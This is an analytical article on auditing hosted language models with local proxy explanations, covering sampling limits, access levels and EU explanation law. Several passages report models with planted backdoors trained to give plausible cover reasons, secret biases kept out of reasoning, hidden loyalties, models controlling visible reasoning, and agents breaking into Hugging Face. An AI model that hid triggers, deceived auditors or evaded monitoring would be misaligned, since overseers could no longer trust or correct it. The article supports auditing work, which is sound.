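Whether a proxy can help an auditor find a fault depends on where the fault lies. If it is in the input, such as a misleading example in a prompt, the proxy receives the same text and may well respond as the target does. If most language models have the fault, the proxy probably has it too. But if only the target has it, testing the proxy won't reveal it.

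### Faults in the prompt

Liu and colleagues tested two practical uses of proxy explanations, both concerning the prompt. The first was to repair a prompt containing poisoned examples, which are worked examples that push the model towards wrong answers. They added such examples until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then deleted every example with a negative attribution and measured accuracy again.

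| How they chose the examples to delete | Film reviews | HellaSwag | PIQA (everyday physics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 87.1% | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| Proxy explanation | 94.0% | 93.5% | 90.7% |
| Direct explanation | 94.2% | 93.7% | 91.5% |

The proxy explanations achieved 93% to 97% of the direct explanations' advantage over random deletion. Liu and colleagues write that proxy explanations accurately identify poisoned examples, but they report only accuracy after deletion, not how many of the deleted examples were poisoned.

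The second use was to shorten prompts. The researchers used Kernel SHAP to rank the worked examples, then deleted the least important ones as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original accuracy. They repeated this 15 times on each of eight tasks. On average, proxy explanations let them delete 55% of the examples and direct explanations 60%. Averaged over the tasks, the proxy's result was 91.3% of the direct one.

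However, random deletion reached about 75% of the direct result because many of the examples were unnecessary. The proxy improved on random deletion by only about two-thirds as much as direct explanations did. It may have done better on poisoned examples because a harmful example tends to cause errors in any model, while ranking useful examples requires a closer match between the proxy and the hosted model.

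These are good results for prompt repair, but they provide little evidence about whether a substitute can reveal misconduct by a model. An analyst repairing a prompt can also see GPT-4o's accuracy fall after deleting the wrong examples, but an auditor who overlooks a hidden rule gets no such warning.

### Faults that many models share

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on pairs of loan applications that differed in one attribute, with up to 2,500 pairs per attribute. They looked for attributes that changed the models' decisions but that the models rarely cited in their written reasoning.

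Five of the seven models favored women, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points depending on the model and the wording. The five included GPT-4.1 and a fairly small open model, Gemma 3 12B, so an auditor who ran the test on Gemma first would have had good reason to repeat it on GPT-4.1.

The auditor would have needed the whole test, though, because a single explanation would probably not reveal such a small bias. A gap of two percentage points changes the outcome for a net 50 of 2,500 applications. For most of the other applications, gender would get an attribution close to zero.

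Other biases appeared in fewer models. Both Gemma models favored formally written applications, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 favored applicants from minority religions by 3.7 points. The remaining models are not necessarily free of these biases. Some openly cited the attribute, which excluded it from their results, some showed no significant effect, and the researchers did not test others on that attribute.

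A proxy can also make an auditor suspect the target of a fault that only the proxy has. Rai and colleagues give the example of a small loan-approval model that matches a larger one's accuracy but bases its decisions on gender and religion. Explanations from this proxy would wrongly suggest that the larger model does too. An auditor therefore needs to test the target for any fault found in the proxy.

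### A rule that only the target has

Suppose a bank uses a hosted model to screen loan applications, and the model refuses everyone from one postcode. The auditor's proxy has no such rule but otherwise judges applications the same way. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that only income and postcode affect the decision.

The table shows the probability of approval for two applicants from the banned postcode, one with a high income and one with a low income. The last two rows give the Shapley values.

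| Fields shown | High income, target | High income, proxy | Low income, target | Low income, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| income | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| postcode | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| both | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Value of income | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Value of postcode | −0.75 | 0 | −0.35 | 0 |

The target refuses the applicant with the high income, but the proxy approves them. The same-answer check fails, so the auditor pays for a direct explanation. In that explanation the postcode scores −0.75, by far the largest value in magnitude, and this reveals the rule to the auditor.

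Both models refuse the applicant with the low income, so the check passes and the auditor uses the proxy explanation. That explanation attributes the refusal entirely to income and gives the postcode a score of zero, which is correct for the proxy. A direct explanation of the hosted model would have given the postcode a score of −0.35, larger in magnitude than the score for income, but the auditor has no reason to pay for one because the check passed.

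As with the "not bad" models, the difference appears only on an altered copy, here one that keeps the postcode but omits the income. If each copy has a 50% chance of keeping each field, a quarter of the copies will be like this, so sending some of them to the target could expose the rule. If the applicant also had a missed payment that was enough for a refusal, the copy would have to omit that too, and only an eighth of the copies would do so.

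A direct explanation can also find such a rule in practice. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after planting actors' names in 0.3% of the training reviews, so that one name always came with a negative label. Putting that name into positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. LIME, run on the affected model with 3,000 copies per review, separated the planted names from random ones well. A proxy trained without those reviews would not have learned to link the name with a negative label.

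Eshuijs and colleagues knew which names to check. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted false clues in training data and tested whether explanations helped someone detect a clue they didn't already know about. They found the explanations ineffective, especially for clues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some explanations also pointed to a clue that the model did not use. A postcode is easy to see in a list of attributions, but an auditor could still dismiss it as noise.

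### How easily a sample misses the rule

Even a direct explanation reveals the rule only if the applicant comes from the banned postcode. For any other applicant, the rule has no effect, so the postcode gets a value of zero.

If the rule affects 1% of applications, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains none of them is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

If a rule affects one application in a hundred, an auditor who explains 50 random applications directly will have none that it affects about 60% of the time. The auditor would need 299 applications for a 95% chance of including at least one. If the rule affects one application in a thousand, a sample of 50 would miss it 95% of the time.

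The task check that screens proxies is even less likely to include an applicant covered by the rule, because it discards inputs on which the two models disagree. This removes every applicant whom the target refused only because of the postcode. If half the applicants from that postcode would have been refused anyway, only that half remains, and the chance that a sample of 50 includes no one from the postcode rises to about 78%.

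Including one applicant affected by the rule in a sample of 50 would hardly change the average fidelity. If the proxy explanation's fidelity were 75% for that applicant and 90% for the other 49, the average would fall by 0.3 points. The proxy would pass, and the auditor would see no sign of the rule.

### From a faithful average to a clean model

An auditor who relied only on proxy explanations to clear the bank's model would be making an argument like this:

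1. On average, proxy explanations predict the target's answers almost as well as direct explanations do.
2. Each proxy explanation in the audit therefore predicts the target's answers well.
3. An explanation that predicts the target's answers well identifies what the target relied on.
4. If the target refused people because of their postcode, the audit would include someone it had refused for that reason.
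5. No proxy explanation gives the postcode any weight.
6. Therefore, the target does not refuse people because of their postcode.

Screening supports the claim about average fidelity, and the auditor can confirm the claim about postcodes by reading the explanations. The three claims in between could each be false. Fidelity can be good on average but poor for 1% of applicants. A formula based on income can predict most of the target's answers for the low-income applicant without identifying the postcode as a cause. A sample of 50 usually includes nobody from the banned postcode.

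A larger sample would fix only the claim about which applicants the audit covers. The proxy doesn't use postcodes, so its explanations would give them no weight even across a million applications, whether or not the target had a postcode rule. The explanations are therefore no evidence about whether the rule exists. An auditor who thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance of such a rule should still put the chance at 5% after reading them.

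The target's own answers do provide evidence. If the target approves someone from the postcode, it doesn't refuse everyone there. The auditor also has a reason to look closer if the target refuses someone whom the proxy approves.

### Disagreements as a guide to where to pay

The best reason to use a proxy in this kind of audit is that its disagreements with the target show where to spend money on direct explanations. The proxy is useful as a comparison because it lacks the target's rule.

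Suppose the auditor has 5,000 applications, of which 50 come from the banned postcode. Half of those 50 applicants would otherwise have been approved, so the rule causes 25 disagreements. If the models also disagree on 5% of the remaining applications for unrelated reasons, the total is about 275 disagreements.

The rule accounts for 9% of these disagreements, although it changes the outcome of only 0.5% of all applications. If the auditor pays for direct explanations of 50 randomly chosen disagreements, the chance of missing the rule is less than 1%. If the 50 are drawn from all the applications instead, there is about a 78% chance that the rule changed none of their outcomes.

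At the GPT-6.2 Astra prices used earlier, it would cost about $58 to collect the target's 5,000 decisions and $578 to get the 50 direct explanations. An auditor who already had the bank's decisions would save the $58.

The auditor may not need explanations to spot the pattern. Counting disagreements by postcode would show about 25 in the banned postcode, where two or three would be normal. Refusals there would also be unusually high, but a poor area can have many refusals for ordinary financial reasons. Counting disagreements allows for this because the proxy assesses the same applicants on the same finances.

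When auditors search for hidden rules, the costly fallback is therefore the most valuable part of Liu and colleagues' method. If they summarised only the proxy explanations, or skipped the disagreements to save money, they would lose the best evidence.

Disagreements are less useful for finding faults when the proxy matches the target poorly. If the models disagreed on 30% of applications for unrelated reasons, the rule would account for fewer than 2% of about 1,500 disagreements, and directly explaining 50 of them would miss it just over 40% of the time. A bias that both models share causes no disagreement, so comparing the target with a proxy that also favored women would not reveal the target's bias. Using several proxies from different companies might help, but five of Arcuschin's seven models, from four companies, had this bias.

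*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) discusses a related comparison, between explanations of models that learned a false clue and explanations of models that didn't. In the loan example, comparing the target's explanation with the proxy's would expose the rule even for the low-income applicant, because the postcode gets −0.35 in the target's and zero in the proxy's. But the auditor has to pay for a direct explanation for this, so it is cheaper to start with the disagreements in the decisions.

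### Tests on models with planted faults

Researchers can test how well explanations reveal faults by planting the faults themselves, so that they know what the explanations should show. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B to return an attacker's chosen label when the input contained a hidden trigger, such as a rare word or a particular sentence. The models still got 84% to 97% of ordinary inputs right, so an auditor who screened a proxy on ordinary inputs would have seen little sign of the fault.

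The researchers asked each affected model for a label and a short reason. They measured how much of the reason's wording came from the input, and flagged inputs where the overlap was unusually low. They set the threshold using 256 clean inputs, aiming to flag no more than 5% of ordinary text. In 37 of 40 combinations of model, task and trigger, fewer than 2% of the triggered inputs produced the attacker's label without being flagged. The worst result was 50%, for one kind of trigger in news articles.

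The check worked much less well when Liu and Zou also trained the model to give plausible reasons for the attacker's label. On news articles, it missed 69% to 92% of the triggered inputs, even with a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary ones. In a more thorough check, the model quoted its evidence, then classified the quotations alone, the article without them and separate parts of the article. This check still missed 46% to 63% of the triggered inputs. Liu and Zou conclude that explanations are useful evidence but not proof.

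Liu and Zou suggest that a second model might help to verify the evidence, but at a higher cost. A small local model would add very little to that cost. A planted explanation couldn't defeat this check, because the auditor could compare the two models' labels and ignore their reasons. If the trigger made the target label a sports article "business", a clean proxy would normally still label it "sports". Liu and Zou didn't test this, and it would work only if the audit sample included inputs containing the trigger.

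A fault can also come from instructions the auditor never sees. Arcuschin and colleagues wrote 20 biases, each in both directions, into Gemma 3 27B's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's text. In half the 80 tests, they told the model to keep the bias out of its reasoning. By comparing pairs of applications, they found 34 of the 40 secret biases and got the direction right every time. They missed the other six because the program that checked the model's reasoning mistook ordinary financial language for a mention of the bias.

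These tests queried the biased model itself. An exact copy of Gemma without the secret instructions would have been useless as a proxy, because its explanations of the same applications would not have changed with the bias. An auditor who wants to explain a bank's system should therefore give the proxy the bank's full prompt or, if that isn't possible, query the bank's system as deployed.

Methods that start from the target's stated reasons have a different weakness. In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify a text and list five weighted factors behind the decision. They changed the weights slightly, sent the factors back and recorded the new probability. A linear formula fitted to these answers shows only which of the stated factors affect the model's reported probability.

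Chen and colleagues tried this on two safety tasks, separating controversial prompts from harmless ones and identifying hateful text. The formulas explained between 16% and 38% of the variation in the reported probabilities. The researchers attribute the weak fit partly to texts on which the model was already nearly certain, so that changing the weights made little difference. The direction of each factor's effect matched people's expectations 60% to 78% of the time, but a match doesn't show that the model relied on the factor.

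The LAMP paper doesn't claim that the stated factors caused the decisions. A model that receives a higher weight for a factor may adjust its probability only because the prompt implies that it should. More importantly for an audit, LAMP can't test a factor that the model leaves out. If a model never mentions postcodes, for example, LAMP has no postcode weight to change. When a change in the applicant's religion altered Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

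A cheap model may be more useful for suggesting what to test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that they didn't disclose when asked. The most effective of its auditing tools used other models to write varied prompts for the target. In Arcuschin's study, too, a language model proposed the attributes to test, given only 30 applications and none of the target's answers.

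A local model could suggest testing the postcode in the same way, but the auditor would also have to try the right postcode. Swapping one permitted postcode for another would change nothing, so the auditor should test every postcode in the bank's records, using an applicant whom the target normally approves. With 500 postcodes and one query for each, this would cost about $6 on Astra.

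## What a proxy explanation is worth to outside auditors and regulators

Most people who want to check a hosted language model can only send it text and read the replies. They include researchers, journalists, consumer groups, firms that build services on the model, and many regulators. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, describes the typical investigator with this black-box access as an outside regulator who arrives after the incident.

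Investigators may see little even when a provider invites them in. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers from the evaluation group METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) says the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

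Proxy explanations suit people with little access and little money, since a proxy that usually agrees with the target can cut the cost of a large audit by about 90%. An auditor can also store an open model's weights and rerun the same explanation years later, or let a critic do so, whereas a hosted model may disappear. Repeating the comparison with the target also requires the target's saved answers.

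With a proxy, an auditor can keep most sensitive records on its own machines. Suppose a consumer group holds 5,000 people's insurance applications and the hosted model's decision on each. To explain every decision directly, the group would have to send the provider 1,000 altered copies of each application. If the proxy agrees with 95% of the recorded decisions, the group needs to send only the 250 applications on which it disagrees for direct explanation. The task check requires up to 50 more, but those can be invented applications if they closely resemble the real ones.

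### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can use | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Customers, researchers, journalists, many regulators |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Customers whose provider returns it |
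| White-box | Weights, internal activity and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | The provider |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, source code, internal test results | The provider, and sometimes chosen auditors |

Papers define terms such as "grey-box access" differently. *AI Forensics* defines it as having the prompts, logs and document stores of a deployed system but not the model's internals. By that definition, a bank that uses a hosted model has grey-box access to its own loan system, even if the provider returns only text. The bank is also better placed than a journalist to use a proxy, because it can give the proxy the full prompt.

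An auditor who runs an open model locally as the proxy has white-box access to it. The auditor can examine the proxy's internal activity and, as Mindful Modeler points out, use its gradients to calculate Shapley values faster. This doesn't give the auditor any more access to the target.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so an auditor can find faults but can't show that none remain.

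One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. To show that a model treats conservatives and liberals alike, a black-box auditor can only collect replies and look for differences. An auditor with white-box access could check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two groups. If no classifier could use that activity to tell the groups apart, the auditor would have much stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander to users' politics.

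Casper and colleagues are particularly critical of black-box explanations. They cite research in which methods that alter the input failed to identify causes reliably, and in which a dishonest developer could make such methods mislead. LIME is easy to deceive because its altered copies of the input lack about half their words and look like nothing a customer would send. A provider could detect these copies and answer them with a harmless model, so that a direct explanation showed no bias while real applicants got biased decisions.

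The provider can't tamper with a proxy explanation in this way, because the altered copies never reach its servers. But the proxy wouldn't have the bias, so its explanations wouldn't reveal it either. The auditor would do better to change one realistic detail in a complete application and send that to the target, because the provider would find it harder to recognise as a test.

### Replies and proposals since

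Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an audit requires at least black-box access. They accept that some audits may need more, but point out that black-box results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This is the main strength of black-box access, and proxy explanations lack it because most of the answers behind them come from a different system. A proxy audit still has the limits of black-box access, and only the findings that the auditor confirms on the target are as faithful.

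Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors to test whether deeper access to a model helps, and by how much. In one task, the network estimated how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. Access to the classifier's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was large enough.

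Access mattered much more for detecting manipulation, in which a developer returned the classifier's answer to a different input. Auditors who saw only the predictions scored 0.50 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Seeing the classifier's raw score and all its internal layers raised their average by about 0.19.

Goyal and colleagues also trained networks to detect lies by four open language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no internal information, the detectors scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they scored with 100 transcripts and one internal layer. Even with full access and all the data, they scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds.

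The fairness and manipulation tests used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the numbers may not hold for hosted language models. The difference between the tasks is still plausible, because an auditor can measure a fairness gap from a model's outputs alone. Someone investigating discrimination with a limited budget should therefore spend it on queries to the target and use a proxy mainly to choose those queries.

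*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators, to clarify what the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models means by "appropriate" access. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a model with sharply increased abilities might call for white-box access. The paper also recommends giving evaluators more time. The outside evaluators Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

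According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, and deeper access is "currently highly limited".

Casper's own paper contains two precedents for a more modest use of proxies, in which the proxy helps to design a test but the result comes from the target model. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on open models, then tried them on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues also describe a proposal in which a developer gives auditors a mock version of its model. The auditors design their tests on the mock model and submit them for use on the real one.

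### What providers can see that outsiders can't

Providers are getting better at reading their models' internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports progress in translating this activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models. But a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult, and the interpretability team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

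Outsiders may be losing access to the reasoning a model writes before answering, one of the few ways they can see how it works. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. These models are also better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

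Perturbation doesn't depend on written reasoning, so it may become more important to outsiders. But a small proxy may be a poor substitute for the hosted model on problems that require a lot of reasoning.

### When the hosted model changes

A provider can change a hosted model without telling anyone, which can invalidate an earlier screening result. Liu and colleagues run their check once per task and set no expiry date for the result. If the hosted model changes the next day, the proxy may no longer resemble it, even though nothing has changed on the auditor's machine.

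An auditor can detect many such changes with a set of control questions. The auditor sends the same 200 inputs twice on the day of the screening, to see how many answers change by chance, and sends them again later. If 2% of the answers change between the same-day runs, an unchanged model would give about four changed answers in a later run, and ten or more less than 1% of the time. An auditor who treats ten or more as a sign of an update would detect one that raised the rate of changed answers to 8% about 96% of the time, but would usually miss one that raised it to only 4%. On GPT-6.2 Astra, each run would cost about $2.

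Models with more random answers need a different test. The auditor asks each control question ten times at the screening and ten times later, then adds up the squared differences in how often each answer appears. The auditor then shuffles the dates among each question's 20 answers and recalculates the total, repeating this a few thousand times. If fewer than 1% of the shuffled totals are as large as the real one, the model has probably changed. With 200 questions, each round would cost about $23.

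The control set should include altered copies as well as complete inputs. LIME and Kernel SHAP depend on how the model handles missing words, and an update could change this without changing the answers to ordinary applications. When a test indicates a change, the auditor can measure the effect on the proxy by resending 50 copies of each of 20 screening inputs. These 1,000 queries cost about $12 and would usually reveal a five-percentage-point fall in fidelity.

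Running the control set before and after the audit helps the auditor detect changes to the model. If the two runs differ, the auditor can't attribute all the answers in between to a single version.

A dated version name, where the provider offers one, reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Providers can surround a model with filters and hidden instructions, and Casper and colleagues note that black-box auditors can't study such filters separately from the model. An auditor who detects a change may therefore not know which part of the system changed. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to the same version, even after the provider releases a newer one, so that other evaluators can repeat the tests.

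Old versions of a model matter most when an investigation starts after the harm. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues count investigating incidents as one of the main parts of overseeing AI, along with auditing before release and monitoring during use. Investigators who arrive after an update may have only the old model's recorded answers. They can still compare a local proxy with those records, but they can't send the old model another altered input to check whether the proxy's explanation is right.

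### When the interface returns no probabilities

Some hosted models return no token probabilities, and Mindful Modeler notes that others return them for only the few most likely tokens. Providers have a reason to be cautious because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, outsiders can use these probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture.

Without probabilities, LIME and Kernel SHAP can detect only changes that alter the visible answer. Suppose a model approves an insurance claim with a probability of 0.95, and removing the claimant's name lowers this to 0.70. The most likely answer is still "approve", so the name appears to have no effect. If the answer stays the same in all 1,000 altered copies, LIME gives every word a coefficient of zero, even if some words shift the probability considerably.

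Kernel SHAP values must add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full and empty inputs. With labels recorded as 1 or 0, that sum can only be 1, 0 or −1. If the model refuses both the real application and a blank one, the values must add up to zero, however strongly the real application influenced the model.

An auditor can check only the labels that a proxy's explanation predicts, not the size of each word's contribution. The explanation can still look more precise than a direct explanation of the hosted model, because a locally run proxy supplies probabilities.

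Repeated sampling is a practical way to test a single detail identified using the proxy. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference when the approval probability drops from 0.95 to 0.70, an auditor needs about 32 answers to each version of the claim, or 64 queries, which cost less than a dollar on Astra. Sampling each of 1,000 different copies this way would be far too expensive.

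### What the law requires an explanation to describe

Companies that make automated decisions about people in the EU may have a legal duty to explain those decisions. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice clarified this right in 2025, in a case that began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

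According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its ruling in case C-203/22, a company that assesses a person's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

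The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds a separate right to an explanation (the European Commission's *Article 86* reproduces the current text). The right applies when a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system, bases a decision that significantly affects someone on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring. If the person believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

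Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides this right. The GDPR right concerns automated decisions, so Article 86 may matter most when an employee makes the final decision with an AI system's help. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Court's interpretation of a meaningful explanation should apply to Article 86 too. It wants explanations to contain enough detail for people to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it.

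It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the package postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems. For the uses that Article 86 covers, those rules now start on December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, outside the postponed sections, which suggests that it has applied since August 2, 2026. But it refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed, so a company could argue that the right has no effect until December 2027, although the GDPR duty already applies.

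### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission can get far more than black-box access to a general-purpose model. Its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on such models began on August 2, 2026. Under *Article 92* of the Act, its AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check the provider's compliance if the information already gathered is insufficient. The Commission can request access to the model and fine a provider that refuses.

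Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access to a model must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it and the ability to alter its state while it runs, and can extend to everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed and require the provider to switch off logging, which would make it harder for the provider to track the evaluators' queries.

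With these powers, the Commission has little need for a proxy, because it can obtain token probabilities and gradients from the target itself. A proxy might help it prepare tests before requesting access, as with the mock models in Casper's paper.

Journalists and consumer groups can't use Article 92, because it gives access only to the Commission and the independent experts it appoints. It also concerns the provider's obligations and systemic risks, not a bank's refusal of one applicant. An outsider who wants to challenge such a refusal has to rely on the bank's explanation, a complaint or their own queries.

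### Could another model's explanation satisfy the duty?

A bank may have to explain a decision made by a hosted model it cannot inspect. It could run a proxy that reached the same decision and send the applicant the proxy's explanation. The 2025 case did not concern this practice, so its wording has to serve as a guide.

The words "actually applied" are the main obstacle. The proxy took no part in the decision, and its reasons may differ from the hosted model's even when their answers match. If the bank tells an applicant that a low income led to the refusal when the hosted model relied on the postcode, the applicant can't challenge the decision effectively. The explanation would also fail the accuracy standard from the US standards agency NIST, quoted by Casper and colleagues, that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process.

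The bank could reply that every usable explanation simplifies. The Court requires an explanation the person can understand, and even a direct LIME explanation only approximates the model's behaviour near one input. If tests on the bank's own applications showed that the proxy predicted the target's decisions almost as well as a direct explanation did, the bank could argue that the difference was immaterial.

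This reply is weak because the bank owes the duty to the individual applicant, and average fidelity is poor evidence about one applicant's case. The bank could also explain one decision directly for about $12 on GPT-6.2 Astra. A proxy therefore saves very little on a single request, though the saving is large enough to justify one in an audit of thousands of decisions.

The Court suggests telling people how different data would have changed the result, and a proxy could still help the bank work this out. The bank might try thousands of changes to an application on the proxy and find that it approves the application with €300 more in monthly income. The bank would then send that version to the hosted model several times. If the model approved it consistently, the bank could tell the applicant so, and the statement would describe the system that made the decision. The bank would have to run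 this test before the provider changed the model, ideally on the day of the decision.

Even a confirmed statement of this kind would cover only part of the duty. The applicant also needs to know which data the bank used and what role the AI system played, such as whether an employee reviewed its output. An attribution cannot supply this information, which comes from the bank's records.

Outside auditors have no such duty to the applicant, so they can use proxy explanations more freely, as leads to test on the target.

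### What an auditor should disclose

Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods. Goyal and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal for "audit cards", standard summaries that would include the level and type of access. The card for a proxy audit needs a few more entries, because readers have to judge how closely the local model represents the hosted one. The table gives an illustrative example for an audit of 2,000 decisions.

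| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Provider, exact model version, settings and full prompt |
| Dates | First and last queries, with the control-question results for both days |
| Proxy | Qwen 2.5 7B, exact version of the weights, any compression, full prompt |
| Agreement rate | Same answer on 1,880 of 2,000 decisions (94%) |
| Fallback rate | Direct explanations for 50 decisions (2.5%), no explanation for the other 70 disagreements |
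| Fidelity to the target | Proxy explanations 84%, direct explanations 90%, always repeating the original answer 78% |

The report should list the agreement rate and the fallback rate separately. If the auditor had paid for a direct explanation of every disagreement, the fallback rate would be 6%, and readers could work it out from the agreement rate. But the auditor explained only 50 of the 120 disagreements, so 70 decisions have no explanation. Those 70 may include the decisions that a hidden rule changed, so the report should also say how the auditor chose the 50.

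The auditor should report fidelity as an absolute figure, alongside the figures it is compared with. In the example, the proxy's explanations reach 93% of the fidelity of direct explanations, but they beat a baseline that always repeats the original answer by only six points, compared with twelve for the direct explanations. The auditor should also give the number of inputs behind these figures and the range of individual scores.

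For free-text answers, the report should state the rule used to decide when two replies counted as the same. If the target model returned only labels, the report should state that the auditor could not check the size of any attribution.

Each finding should name the model it describes. "Postcode had the largest effect on Qwen's answers" is a result about the proxy, whereas an auditor can publish "Changing the postcode reversed the hosted model's decision in 40 of 50 applications on December 1" without mentioning the proxy, because it is a result about the target. Where privacy permits, the auditor should also publish the target's recorded answers so that others can check the findings.
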